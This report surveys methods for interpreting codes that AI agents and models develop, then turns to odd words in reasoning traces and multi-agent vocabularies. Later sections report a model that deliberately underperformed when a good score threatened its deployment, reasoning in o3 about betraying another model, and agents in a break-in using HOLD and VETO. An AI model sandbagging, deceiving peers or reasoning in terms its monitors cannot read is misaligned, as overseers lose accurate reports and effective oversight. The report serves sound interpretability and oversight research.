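Homonyms are ambiguous even to a reader who has the complete dictionary. On a telephone keypad, each key from 2 to 9 stands for three or four letters, so 4663 can be "good", "home" or "gone". If a code expresses 32 equally common meanings with 16 symbols, two meanings to each, a reader who knows the code still has one bit of uncertainty per symbol. A message of ten symbols has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible readings. Context usually rules out most of them, and Conklin notes that the meanings of a homonym in human languages tend to belong to different contexts. But a reader can use context only after working out some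 of the symbols around the homonym.

Entangled symbols, which express several parts of a meaning at once, may be even harder to read. The English word "was" is a mild example, since it marks both past tense and a singular subject. Suppose a code names 25 subjects and 25 verbs. If each subject and verb has its own symbol, the dictionary needs 50 entries, or 400 with eight synonyms for each. It needs 625 if every combination has a different symbol, and knowing the entry for "Ollie loves" doesn't help a reader decode "Ollie hates".

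Conklin scored all three properties in the game with sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood", again on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Small networks | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Homonymy | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Entanglement | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Synonymy was the lowest of the three at every size. The ranking is rough because the differences are mostly small and each score measures something different. It also depends on the method, since Boldt and Mortensen found more synonymy than homonymy when they measured whole units of meaning in other games.

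These kinds of variation have already misled researchers. The large networks' codes conveyed nearly all new sentences of a familiar kind correctly, but scored only 0.14 for topographic similarity, compared with 0.62 for a perfectly regular code. Conklin argues that earlier studies missed the structure in such codes because their measures treated all variation as a lack of structure. He points out that a code with synonyms can still be compositional, since each synonym can still combine with the rest of the message. But the scores don't show how much of the confusion came from synonyms and how much from entanglement.

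The history of ciphers also supports the objection. The Cryptiana blog post *papal ciphers from 16th to 18th century* (2021) notes that programs that solve homophonic ciphers "in an instant" struggle with Vatican ciphers, whose symbols vary in length and run together without a break. Finding where one symbol ends and the next begins was harder than dealing with the synonyms. *Applying hierarchical clustering to homophonic substitution ciphers using historical corpora* (Lehofer, 2022) also tested automatic grouping on artificial ciphers in four languages and found it effective for texts longer than the unicity distance.

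Homonyms may also last longer than synonyms. *Stability and evolution of synonyms and homonyms in signaling game* (2022) reports signs that true synonyms are rare in human languages, while homonyms are common. In the simulations of *Language structure in the n-object naming game* (2008), synonyms faded, as they do in the naming game with one object, but some homonyms remained. Homonyms became rarer when the agents had more possible words to choose from.

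A larger vocabulary may therefore replace homonyms with synonyms. This helps an auditor who can run the receiver and test which symbols are interchangeable, but it is less clearly helpful to one who has only a log. The Copiale researchers could check each guess about a group of symbols by looking for German words. Without a known language to check against, two symbols with similar contexts may be synonyms or opposites, and a longer log may not show which.

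## Methods for reading a learned code, and how well they work

An auditor who has no known language to compare the code with usually needs other evidence from outside the code, most commonly a record of what the sender observed when it sent each message.

### Dictionaries from co-occurrence

The simplest approach counts how often each symbol appears with each state. Raw counts can mislead, because a very common symbol appears often with everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often symbol s and meaning m occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

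PMI(s, m) = log₂ [p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m))].

Normalised PMI (NPMI) divides this by −log₂ p(s, m). The result is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together. In the game with four cups, where the ball is in the north a quarter of the time, four kinds of symbol would get these scores for north:

| Symbol | p(symbol) | p(symbol and north) | PMI | NPMI |
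|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only symbol for north | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 |
| One of two equally common synonyms | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2 bits | 0.67 |
| A rare synonym, used for one north in ten | 1/40 | 1/40 | 2 bits | 0.38 |
| A homonym for north and south | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 bit | 0.5 |

The rare synonym always means north, yet it scores lower than the homonym, which leaves the receiver to guess between two cups. A dictionary that keeps only pairs above some NPMI threshold can therefore omit reliable synonyms and include ambiguous symbols.

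Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) to build dictionaries for 16 pairs of agents in *Speaking Your Language*. The sender sees five neighbouring numbers from a longer sequence, one of them hidden, and sends three symbols from an alphabet of 26. The receiver sees the whole sequence and must pick the hidden number from a list of candidates. Every pair succeeded more than 98% of the time. In one code, 7 meant "two places to the right of" and the pair 0, 2 meant the number 18, so the message 7, 0, 2 pointed to the number two places to the right of 18.

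To check the dictionaries, the researchers used their entries to write new messages and sent these to the receiver. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

| Message written from the dictionary | Average accuracy | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message for a place in the sequence, such as "first" | 90% | 94% |
| Whole message for a number and its place | 36% | 37% |
| Message built from a number part and a place part | 30% | 78% |
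| The same with the place part blanked out | 22% | 28% |

The 90% figure overstates how well the dictionaries worked, because it applies only to a kind of message that made up about 1% of those the agents used. For the rest, the receiver did far worse with the dictionary's messages than with the sender's own, so the dictionaries missed most of what the messages conveyed. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy in this test.

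Their method has a setting for symbols with several meanings but none for synonyms. The best threshold for the first kind of message was an NPMI of 0.9. If a meaning makes up 1% of the data, a message that never means anything else must account for about 60% of that meaning's uses to reach 0.9. Two messages can't both do this, so the meaning could not have two entries even if the agents had two messages for it. At a threshold of 0.5, which worked best for whole messages about numbers, an unambiguous message would need to account for only 1% of the uses.

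### Finding units and rules

A dictionary also needs to identify the units that carry meaning, which may be single symbols or longer strings. Boldt and Mortensen find them with an algorithm called CSAR, for "count, select, ablate, repeat":

1. Count how often each string of neighbouring symbols appears with each combination of attributes.
2. Select the string and meaning with the highest mutual information.
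3. Remove that string and meaning from every record in which they occur together.
4. Repeat with what is left.

The third step helps with synonyms. If 3 is the only symbol for north, knowing whether it occurred gives 0.81 bits of information about whether the ball is in the north. If 3 and 7 are equally common synonyms, each gives only 0.29 bits, so both rank lower. But once the algorithm has removed the 3s and the norths they stood for, 7 accounts for every remaining north.

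Boldt and Mortensen tested CSAR on artificial codes with known units, many of which had three forms for each meaning. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of entries that are correct with the share of true units found. CSAR scored 0.79 for exact matches and 0.90 with partial credit, while the best older method scored 0.38 and 0.73. Scores fell most when samples were small, units overlapped, or forms expressed several meanings at once.

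CSAR was also run on English captions, with the objects in each picture as the meanings. It correctly paired both "bicycle" and "bike" with bicycles, but it also paired "bathroom" with sinks and "snow" with skis, because those things often appear together in pictures. A person who knows English can spot these errors, but in a learned code they would look like correct pairings.

It is much harder to tell where units begin and end without a record of meanings. Morfessor, a program that splits text into parts without using meanings, found the forms in the artificial codes almost as well as CSAR, with an F1 score of 0.83 against 0.87. But on three codes that trained agents had developed for coloured shapes, Morfessor's units averaged about seven to eight symbols, roughly the length of a whole message, while CSAR's averaged fewer than two. Nobody knows the true units of these codes, and the two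 averages weight the units differently, but the programs clearly divide the messages differently.

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents a method that looks for rules instead of counting. ASRD groups messages by one attribute of the picture, such as whether a shape is a circle, and finds the positions where every message in the group has the same symbol. It then discards positions that have the same symbol in all groups. In one code for pictures of two shapes, seven of the ten positions never changed. The other three carried some information about which shapes were in the picture and whether they were filled, but none about how they were arranged.

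ASRD worked best on the codes of agents that described pairs of shapes, but those agents found the right picture only 24–36% of the time. Agents trained on photographs of people, animals and round objects succeeded about 95% of the time, but at least one of their codes tended to use a whole message for a single concept, such as skateboarding. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that ASRD may struggle with such codes.

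Synonyms are a serious problem for ASRD. If the sender marks a circle with 12 in half of its messages and with 4 in the other half, that position is no longer constant and ASRD misses the rule. For the pictures of shapes, the researchers reduced this variation by dropping any message that made up less than 15% of a sender's messages for a given combination of shapes and arrangement. This removes rare synonyms, including any that a sender uses only in unusual cases. If a sender had seven equally common messages for one combination, each would make up 14.3% and the filter would remove them all.

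### Translation into English

Andreas and colleagues matched machine messages with English phrases by what a listener should believe after receiving them. For a message z and a possible state x of the sender, Bayes' rule gives

β(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / p(z),

where all the probabilities also take into account what the listener already knows. The score for translating z as z′ is the average difference between the two beliefs:

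q(z, z′) = average over situations of Σ β(x | z) ln [β(x | z) / β(x | z′)].

It is zero if both messages lead to the same beliefs, and the best translation is the phrase with the lowest score.

Matching messages by the listener's actions, rather than by its beliefs, can produce false translations. Suppose that a machine has a word for "hexagon", and that the listener's language has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", depending on the size of the shape. If only "few" makes the listener pull the right lever for the hexagon, matching by action gives "few", although a hexagon has many sides. Matching by belief gives "many". There is also a proven limit on how much expected reward the listener loses when messages are matched by belief. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the score is at most D, a listener that makes the best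 choice given its beliefs loses at most √(2D). With a score of 0.02, it loses at most 0.2. Once the score reaches 0.5, the limit is no longer informative, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

Synonyms cause little trouble here, because two symbols that lead to the same beliefs get the same translation. The auditor can also get p(z | x) from the sender's policy, without waiting for a rare synonym to appear in a log. The English side is harder, because it needs a record of people playing the same game. For the game in which two cars cross an intersection, Andreas and colleagues collected nearly 400 games with more than 2,000 messages. They tested whether a model of a human listener could tell from a translated message which of two situations a car had been in. The model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages that people had written.

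Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, translated agents' messages into English without a record of people playing the game. The agents described photographs in messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The translation system started with a model trained on English, then learned from the agents' messages and from human captions for photographs, without being told which message went with which caption. It trained partly by back-translation, in which it translates a text into the other language and learns to recover the original.

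The researchers compared four games, which differed in the pictures the receiver had to rule out. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human caption, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Other pictures in the game | Agents' accuracy with ten pictures | Share of vocabulary used | Message entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each of several other categories | 78% | 66% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
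| Same category, such as other giraffes | 71% | 56% | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Chosen at random | 80% | 68% | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Same broad group, such as other animals | 77% | 73% | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| Untrained agents | 14% | 100% | 14.3 | 0.07 |

These scores are low, but the same system scored only 5.7 when it translated Chinese captions into English, with fewer captions to learn from. The contrast with untrained agents shows that the system was using some regularity in the trained agents' messages. On a separate measure of how well a text fits a picture, the best translations scored 0.19, translations of untrained agents' messages scored 0.15, and human captions scored 0.29. The best translations therefore closed less than a third of the gap between translations of untrained agents' messages and human captions.

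The translations often named the main object correctly and then added something that wasn't in the picture. One ended with "and a mouse", although there was no mouse. Levy and colleagues suggest that the system had learned how long captions usually are and padded its translations to that length. Such additions are hard to detect without the picture, because they are as fluent as the rest.

Levy and colleagues also suggest that a wide vocabulary and high entropy make a code harder to translate. The code with the highest entropy did get the worst translations, but the one with the lowest entropy got only the second best. Two games had almost the same entropy, 7.7 and 7.8, but BLEU scores of 9.2 and 6.9. Entropy rises when agents make finer distinctions as well as when they use synonyms, so the experiment doesn't show how much synonyms hurt translation. The researchers propose a future test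 that translates messages into English and back, then checks whether the receiver still understands them. Synonyms wouldn't count against a code in that test, since a message could come back in different symbols and still be understood.

### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity measures how systematic a code is. It is the correlation between how different two inputs are and how different their messages are, computed over all pairs of inputs.

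A code for four coloured shapes shows how synonyms affect the score. In both versions below, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape, but the second version has two letters for each colour:

| Input | Without synonyms | With synonyms for colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AC | AC |
| Red square | AD | ED |
| Blue circle | BC | BC |
| Blue square | BD | FD |

We can measure the distance between inputs by the number of attributes that differ, and the distance between messages by the number of letters that differ:

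| Pair | Distance between inputs | Without synonyms | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The correlation is 1 without synonyms and 0.5 with them, although both codes follow the same rule and a reader with the dictionary can understand either perfectly. If the shapes had synonyms too, every pair of messages could differ in both letters. All the message distances would then be 2, and the correlation would be undefined.

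Conklin points out that flexible word order lowers the score in the same way. In the game with sentences, small networks' codes scored 0.21 and large networks' codes scored 0.14, although both worked equally well for familiar kinds of sentence. The five codes that Boldt and Mortensen analysed scored between 0.04 and 0.39. The code with the most synonymy scored lowest, but the code with the least scored only 0.17, so synonyms can't explain all the differences.

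A low score is therefore poor evidence that a code lacks structure. An auditor who already knows which symbols are synonyms can merge them before computing the score, which would raise it in the example from 0.5 back to 1. The auditor still couldn't tell from the score what any symbol means.

### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that an analyst trains to predict some fact about the sender's situation from the symbols it sends. If the probe does better than chance on new messages, the symbols carry information about that fact. For example, a probe in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) identified an agent's situation 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

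Poor accuracy is harder to interpret, because the probe may be too weak or may have had too few examples. *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units* (2024) treats a probe's result as a lower limit on the information present. In the cup game, a probe that reduces the uncertainty about the ball from 2 bits to 0.5 shows that the symbols carry at least 1.5 bits. The limit still holds when the code has synonyms, but it can fall further below the true amount, because the probe has to learn each synonym from its own examples.

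A probe also tests only for meanings the analyst thought of. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained 25 pairs of simulated vehicles. In each pair, one vehicle flies and can see which of four sectors contains a goal, and the other drives to the goal, guided by messages made up of four possible symbols. The pairs reached the goal 98% of the time, but a decoder that predicted the sector from the symbols was right only 54% of the time, compared with 45% for always naming the most common sector. The symbols carried about as much information about which direction to steer as about the sector, so a test for the sector alone would have missed much of their meaning.

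Probing works with vocabularies as large as the 250 speech units that Labrak et al. matched to phonemes. An auditor can use the phoneme labels to group candidate synonyms without running the receiver.

For image generators, *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (2025) trains a network to identify concepts from codebook vectors and then works out which entries matter for each concept. Because the network's input is vectors instead of row numbers, it responds similarly to two entries with nearly equal vectors, so what it learns about a common entry can also apply to a rare near-synonym.

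### Changing the messages

Probes can't show whether the receiver uses the information they find, so an auditor has to change the messages and see how the receiver responds. Lipinski and colleagues did this by blanking out the part of a message they had read as giving the place. Average accuracy fell from 30% to 22%, close to chance, which supports their reading. Accuracy with the full messages varied widely between pairs, though, from 78% for the best pair to far less for others.

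Removing symbols one at a time can hide synonyms that substitution could identify. Suppose an auditor wants to know which symbol the cup code needs for north. If the auditor forbids the sender to use 3, the sender switches to 7 and the score stays the same. If the auditor allows 3 again and forbids 7, the score still doesn't change, so neither symbol seems to matter. The auditor would have to forbid both at once to see the effect, or all eight in a code with eight synonyms for north.

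The number of possible substitutions grows quickly with the size of the codebook. An image codebook with 16,384 entries has about 134 million pairs. Testing each entry only against its 12 nearest neighbours reduces this to at most about 197,000, but misses any synonyms that are far apart in the codebook.

Chauhan and Bera replaced the sender with one from another run, and success fell from 98% to 14%. They then looked for the renaming of the four symbols that would best make the new sender's messages work with the old receiver. This recovered only 17% of the loss, compared with 9% for a control with shuffled symbols. If the codes had differed only in their labels, renaming should have recovered nearly all of the loss. A dictionary for one run may therefore be of little use for another, even with only four symbols.

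### What each method needs

The methods differ in the access they require and in the size of the vocabularies on which researchers have tried them:

| Method | What it needs besides the messages | Examples of codes tested |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI dictionary | The sender's states, and the receiver to check entries | 26 symbols in a number game |
| CSAR | The sender's states, divided into attributes | 32 symbols in games, 1,000 words in English captions |
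| ASRD | The sender's states, divided into attributes | Ten-symbol messages about pictures |
| Matching by belief | The sender and its possible states, and a record of people playing the same game | Vectors in simple games |
| Unsupervised translation | English text about the same kinds of things | 64 symbols in picture games |
| Topographic similarity | The sender's states and a way to measure distance between them | 26 to 32 symbols in games |
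| Probing | Labels for the sender's states, and sometimes internal vectors | 250 speech units, image codebooks |
| Substitution | The receiver | 16,384 entries in an image codebook |

Only unsupervised translation can recover the meanings of messages without access to the agents or their states, and it still requires knowing what the messages are about. Levy and colleagues knew that their messages described photographs and could supply thousands of captions in the right style. An auditor with a log from an unknown system might not know which English text to use.

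The largest vocabularies in the table are for images, speech and ordinary English, where people can judge the results directly. Tests on codes that agents invent in games used at most 64 symbols. None of these studies applied its method to a private vocabulary that a language model uses for its reasoning.

Some methods need a record of the sender's states, which is harder to get when a model uses the code for its own reasoning. Researchers have the question the model was given, but the state that matters is usually an intermediate result, such as a sum the model has just worked out, and nobody has a list of those. If researchers built the code by compressing English reasoning, they can use the original English in place of the missing states. Abstract Chain-of-Thought eventually chooses its symbols without any English reasoning to compress, but an auditor could still swap symbols and see how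 the answer changes.

The auditor could also study the hidden states at the symbols' positions. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to vectors that agents exchanged about photographs. They used sparse autoencoders to break the vectors into features, some of which corresponded to high-level concepts. Asking the model to define its own symbols needs less access, but the auditor would have to test those definitions like any other dictionary.

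## Familiar words that models use in unfamiliar senses

English words can mislead an auditor more than invented symbols can, because they look easier to read. An auditor who finds the symbol 3 in a log knows that it needs explaining, but one who finds the word "north" already has a meaning in mind and may never check it.

Suppose the sender in the cup game uses the words "north", "south", "east" and "west" instead of numbers, and training pairs the words with the cups at random. On average, one of the four words is paired with the cup it names. A person who trusts the words will be far more confident than someone who guesses, but will still find the ball only a quarter of the time, as a guesser would.

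A partial change in a word's meaning is harder to notice than a complete one. If a model uses "approved" in its ordinary sense 95% of the time, a few spot checks may find nothing unusual.

Strange wording doesn't always involve a change of meaning, so it helps to keep three things apart:

- Changed sense: a word has a different effect on the model from the one a human reader would expect. The auditor has to learn the new meaning.
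- Difficult style: the words have their usual meanings, but the way they are put together makes them hard to follow. A plain paraphrase is enough.
- Verbal habit: the model repeats a word that contributes little or nothing. The auditor can ignore it.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, studied changed senses under controlled conditions, by giving a model a word whose intended meaning they had chosen. Their main experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google:

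1. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding, the vector the model looks up for that word, started as a copy of the one for "accurate" or "single".
2. They took 700 questions and added a request to each, in the form "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. They paired each question with responses that showed the intended behaviour, such as answering in one sentence, and with the model's usual response.
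3. They adjusted the new word's embedding until the model favoured the intended responses. The rest of the model stayed frozen.
4. They asked the model what the new word meant.
5. They put the model's definition in the word's place and measured whether it had the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation.

The training examples never described the behaviour, so the model had to infer a definition from the embedding's effect. The model could process the new word as input but could not generate it.

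The researchers scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

score = (result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour).

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. A score of 98% therefore means the answers averaged about two sentences. A score above 100% means the behaviour was stronger than in the training examples.

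| Intended behaviour | New word | Long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The best synonym is the most effective of several that the model generated. The first one closed only 25% of the gap on average.

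To produce the long definitions, Gemma answered twelve questions about each new word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemma's answers may have shown the behaviour as well as described it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", where Gemini may have picked up on how often Gemma used the word. A high score therefore shows that the answers contained enough information to reproduce the behaviour, but not that Gemma could describe it. In some cases it clearly could, as when it wrote that responses to the word for wrong answers showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

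An auditor would want a definition that matches what the word does, whatever its designers intended. By that standard, the definition for long answers is good because its score of 39%, though low, is close to the word's own 36%. The definition for "like" is poor because it scored 32%, while the word scored 103%.

The definition for wrong answers shows a weakness of the test. It included instructions to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but so are plausible mistakes, and a score for wrongness doesn't distinguish between them. A definition can therefore pass the test while describing a different behaviour.

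New words can also stand for things that English has no word for. The researchers trained one such word to elicit answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma met this criterion 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. For short answers, which are easy to recognise, the examples worked better (92% against 74%).

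### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

The idea of testing definitions came from an informal early experiment. The researchers had trained a word for one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms, which included "absence", "no" and "lack". According to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the team expected something like "concise" and at first thought "lack" was a failure.

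When researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to a question, Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. The same phrase cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. When the researchers asked Gemma for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, the method was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." According to the blog post, asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" conveys something that the researchers' own label missed.

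Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. People find them odd or unrelated to the new word, but they consistently have the same effect on the model. In this report's terms, they are near-synonyms by effect, and plug-in evaluation is a form of substitution test. If one copy of Gemma asked another for a "lack" answer, a human reader might think something was missing, but the second copy would give a short answer.

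Most of the other examples are weaker. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery, and asking for a "tiny" one closed 24% for wrong answers. Some synonyms are also easy to understand, such as "statement", which was the best one for one-sentence answers.

The models' synonym lists also seem to reflect the existing word from which each new word's embedding was copied. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". A model's definition of a new word may therefore partly describe the word it was copied from.

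These words had some effect, since "identical" closed 57% of the gap for short answers. But any unusual request might shorten a response. A useful control would be to ask for a "purple" answer, or try a few dozen other arbitrary adjectives, and see how much of the gap they close. It would also help to test "lack" on models from other companies, because Gemma and Gemini are both from Google and may have learned the association from similar training.

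### Odd words in reasoning traces

Hewitt's team knew what each new word was supposed to do, but when training changes how a model uses words in its own reasoning, nobody has a list of the correct meanings. Bronson Schoen describes many such words in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an August 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He works at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems might secretly pursue goals of their own, and he has read large numbers of reasoning traces that OpenAI doesn't show to users.

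One of these traces, from joint research by Apollo and OpenAI, comes from OpenAI's o3 model before its safety training. The model is filling out a survey about which abilities a future copy of itself should have. Its reasoning includes the sentence "Maybe there is prior tasks across illusions foundation." Other words are easier to follow, at least some of the time:

| Word | What it seems to mean |
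|---|---|
| craft | Start writing the final answer |
| myself | This running copy of the model, as distinct from "ChatGPT" |
| watchers | Whoever checks the work |
| gloom | There is no solution |
| illusions | Sometimes a false appearance, as in "illusions of passing test", but often unclear |
| vantage | Perhaps a point of view, as in "vantage of conversation" |
| disclaim | Unclear, though "disclaim illusions" makes sense more often than "illusions" alone |

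The model uses "craft" in nearly its ordinary sense, mainly as a verbal habit, but it uses "myself" in a changed sense that affects its decisions. In a game where each player can cooperate or betray the other, Schoen has seen the model reason that its opponent is probably ChatGPT, that ChatGPT's training will make it cooperate, and that "myself" can therefore betray it. A reader who assumed that "myself" and "ChatGPT" were the same could not follow the argument.

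The researchers also counted how often the model used these words. Early in training, the words were about as rare as in web text from 2017, before language models were writing much of it. They became far more common as OpenAI trained the model to be more capable. The model used them more often per token of reasoning on graduate-level science questions than on tests of its alignment, so they probably did not develop mainly to hide misbehaviour.

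Schoen's impression is that the words make good sense about a third of the time. He adds that these cases are the closest to ordinary English, and that there is an obvious "streetlight effect", in which people find meaning where they already know how to look. Some of the other two-thirds might have a consistent meaning that differs from the English one, and some of the apparently clear cases could be misreadings.

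Meanings also shifted during training. A second model judged what "watchers" and "scoreboard" referred to, and as training went on, it more often judged that they meant someone outside the task. Early on, a watcher might be the program that checked the answer to one problem, but later it was more often someone who might judge the model's answers as a whole. A dictionary based on early traces would have gone out of date.

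Schoen says that models use "train", "evaluation" and "benchmark" as near-synonyms. An auditor who relied on the usual distinctions might conclude that a model thought it was in training when it thought it was being tested.

A model may also write that it "remembers" seeing this exact prompt before when it hasn't. Schoen compares this to half-remembering which paper a result came from. The word seems to introduce a loose association, so it isn't evidence of what was in the training data.

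Asking a model what it means by a word doesn't help much. OpenAI's models write their reasoning in one channel and their answer in another. When someone asks about "illusions", the model replies in the answer channel that it has never heard of this usage. Hewitt's team had more success, but they had trained their new word to do one specific thing, and their questions included the request used in training to make sure that the word had its usual effect. According to the blog post on their work, researchers don't yet know when this kind of self-description works.

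### Shorthand, habit or no stable meaning

A penalty on length, which would encourage shorthand, doesn't explain the odd words well. Schoen does compare the traces to notes on a phone, which make sense mainly to the person who wrote them, and if training rewards only the answer, nothing pushes the reasoning back towards standard English. But efficient shorthand should be short and precise. These traces often repeat the whole question, and they use "illusions" for many things, although the model has thousands of rare tokens that could each have had one meaning.

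Schoen's best guess is that training, for some unknown reason, makes the model repeat certain words, and that the model then sometimes finds a use for them. The traces contain long loops of repetition, some with apparent attempts to stop. One loop includes the sentence "I need to get marinade out of my brain."

A third possibility is that many of the words have no stable meaning. Schoen thinks they fall somewhere between pure noise and an elaborate hidden code, but much closer to noise. Even a meaningless word could still be useful, because a model can do hidden computation at its position, as with reserved reasoning tokens. Schoen mentions research in which models seemed to benefit from long runs of dots.

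Editing the traces could help separate these explanations. Suppose an auditor changes one word throughout a trace and lets the model continue from there:

| Edit | Shorthand | Leftover habit | Filler used for computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the word with its supposed meaning | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Replace it with an unrelated word | Answers change | Little change | Little change |
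| Delete it | Answers change | Little change | Answers get worse |

If Schoen's guess is right, some uses of a word should behave like shorthand and others like habit. The auditor would also have to make similar edits to ordinary words, since any unfamiliar text might disrupt the model. Schoen knows of no public results on what happens inside a model when it uses these words. Outsiders can't easily do the experiment, because gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released openly, doesn't have the odd vocabulary.

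Ambiguous words make it hard to prove that a model misbehaved. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that the most time-consuming part of a paper with OpenAI was probably checking whether each suspicious trace had an innocent explanation. In one set of tests, models sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. In 50% to 60% of those cases, the reasoning listed five or more motives, such as confusion about the instructions or a belief that the user wanted wrong answers. The researchers could identify the motive better by varying the consequences of a good score than by reading the model's reasoning. The model underperformed only when a good score threatened its own deployment or capabilities.

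### Phrases that spread through simulated towns

In a group of agents, a word's changed sense can become a convention. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that most tests of AI agents resemble short exams, while real systems may run for weeks or months. Their company, Emergence AI, therefore built simulated towns where agents live together for long periods.

The second round of experiments put 80 agents in eight towns for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single model, and the eighth had a mixture. The agents could vote, earn money and gain or lose reputation. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a commentary on The Guardian's report of the findings, lists several phrases that caught on:

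| Phrase | Used by agents running on | Local meaning |
|---|---|---|
| the ledger remembers | Mistral | There is a record of what you do, and it will affect your reputation |
| name-first | Claude | Putting your name to a claim and taking responsibility for it |
| clean null | OpenAI's models | A verified absence of a signal, which counts as evidence |
| cold read | A mixture of models | A check by someone with no stake in the result |
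| forge-smith | DeepSeek | An agent that builds tools for others |

Agents used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times and "cold read" 1,472 times. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) notes that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. The topics are less surprising because, as SmarterArticles points out, agents that can lose their reputation have more reason to talk about trust.

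SmarterArticles argues that the agents' messages were compressed, not encrypted. For example, a Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The phrase is baffling at first, but a reader who knows that agents called independent reviewers "cold hands" can work out that the paper had been through three independent reviews and had improved after each one. Some news reports instead treated such phrases as an attempt at secrecy. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reported that up to half of the messages in some towns were indecipherable, and the headline of Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) made a similar claim.

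That is a good argument against a deliberate cipher, but it rests on examples that journalists chose. As of late September, Emergence had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not test how many messages could be worked out this way.

Human reviewers could not follow about 55% of the Gemini agents' messages in the first days, according to the commentary. The figure was around 50% for OpenAI's models, over 40% for Claude and about 20% for DeepSeek, while Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly legible. These figures include only the messages that reviewers knew they didn't understand. A programmer might read "clean null" as a missing value, which is nearly the opposite of its local meaning, and count the message as clear. Qwen agents, though among the most legible in the towns, used "red" and "green" for objects without any colour in the guessing game described at the start.

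Local terms can also become part of the tools that agents use. Baronchelli reports that an agent in one town made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. To interpret that result, an auditor would need to know which tests the tool accepted as adequate. Agents in the Hugging Face break-in used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions involving shared infrastructure. The ordinary meaning of "veto" suggests that the action stopped, but an auditor could confirm this only from a record of what the agents did next.

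*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), a preprint by Henry Price, Baronchelli and others, traced names through 2,557,395 messages from simulated towns, simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared. Adoption was most common near the agent that coined the name, and in the towns and on the social network, shorter names were adopted more often. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. An auditor with limited time could start with those, since they are widely used and tied to actions the auditor can observe.

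### Difficult style without a change of meaning

AI-written English can be hard to read even when every word has its usual meaning. *When Students Write with AI* (2026) gives the example of a "requirement-to-check-to-decision loop" from a student's research paper. The phrase refers to an engineering design workflow, but the reader has to guess how the requirement, the check and the decision are related.

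Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. These include:

- stacks of three or more nouns, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- things that act like people or animals, as when a line of code "swallows" an error
- long distances between words that belong together
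- clauses that leave out "that" or "which"
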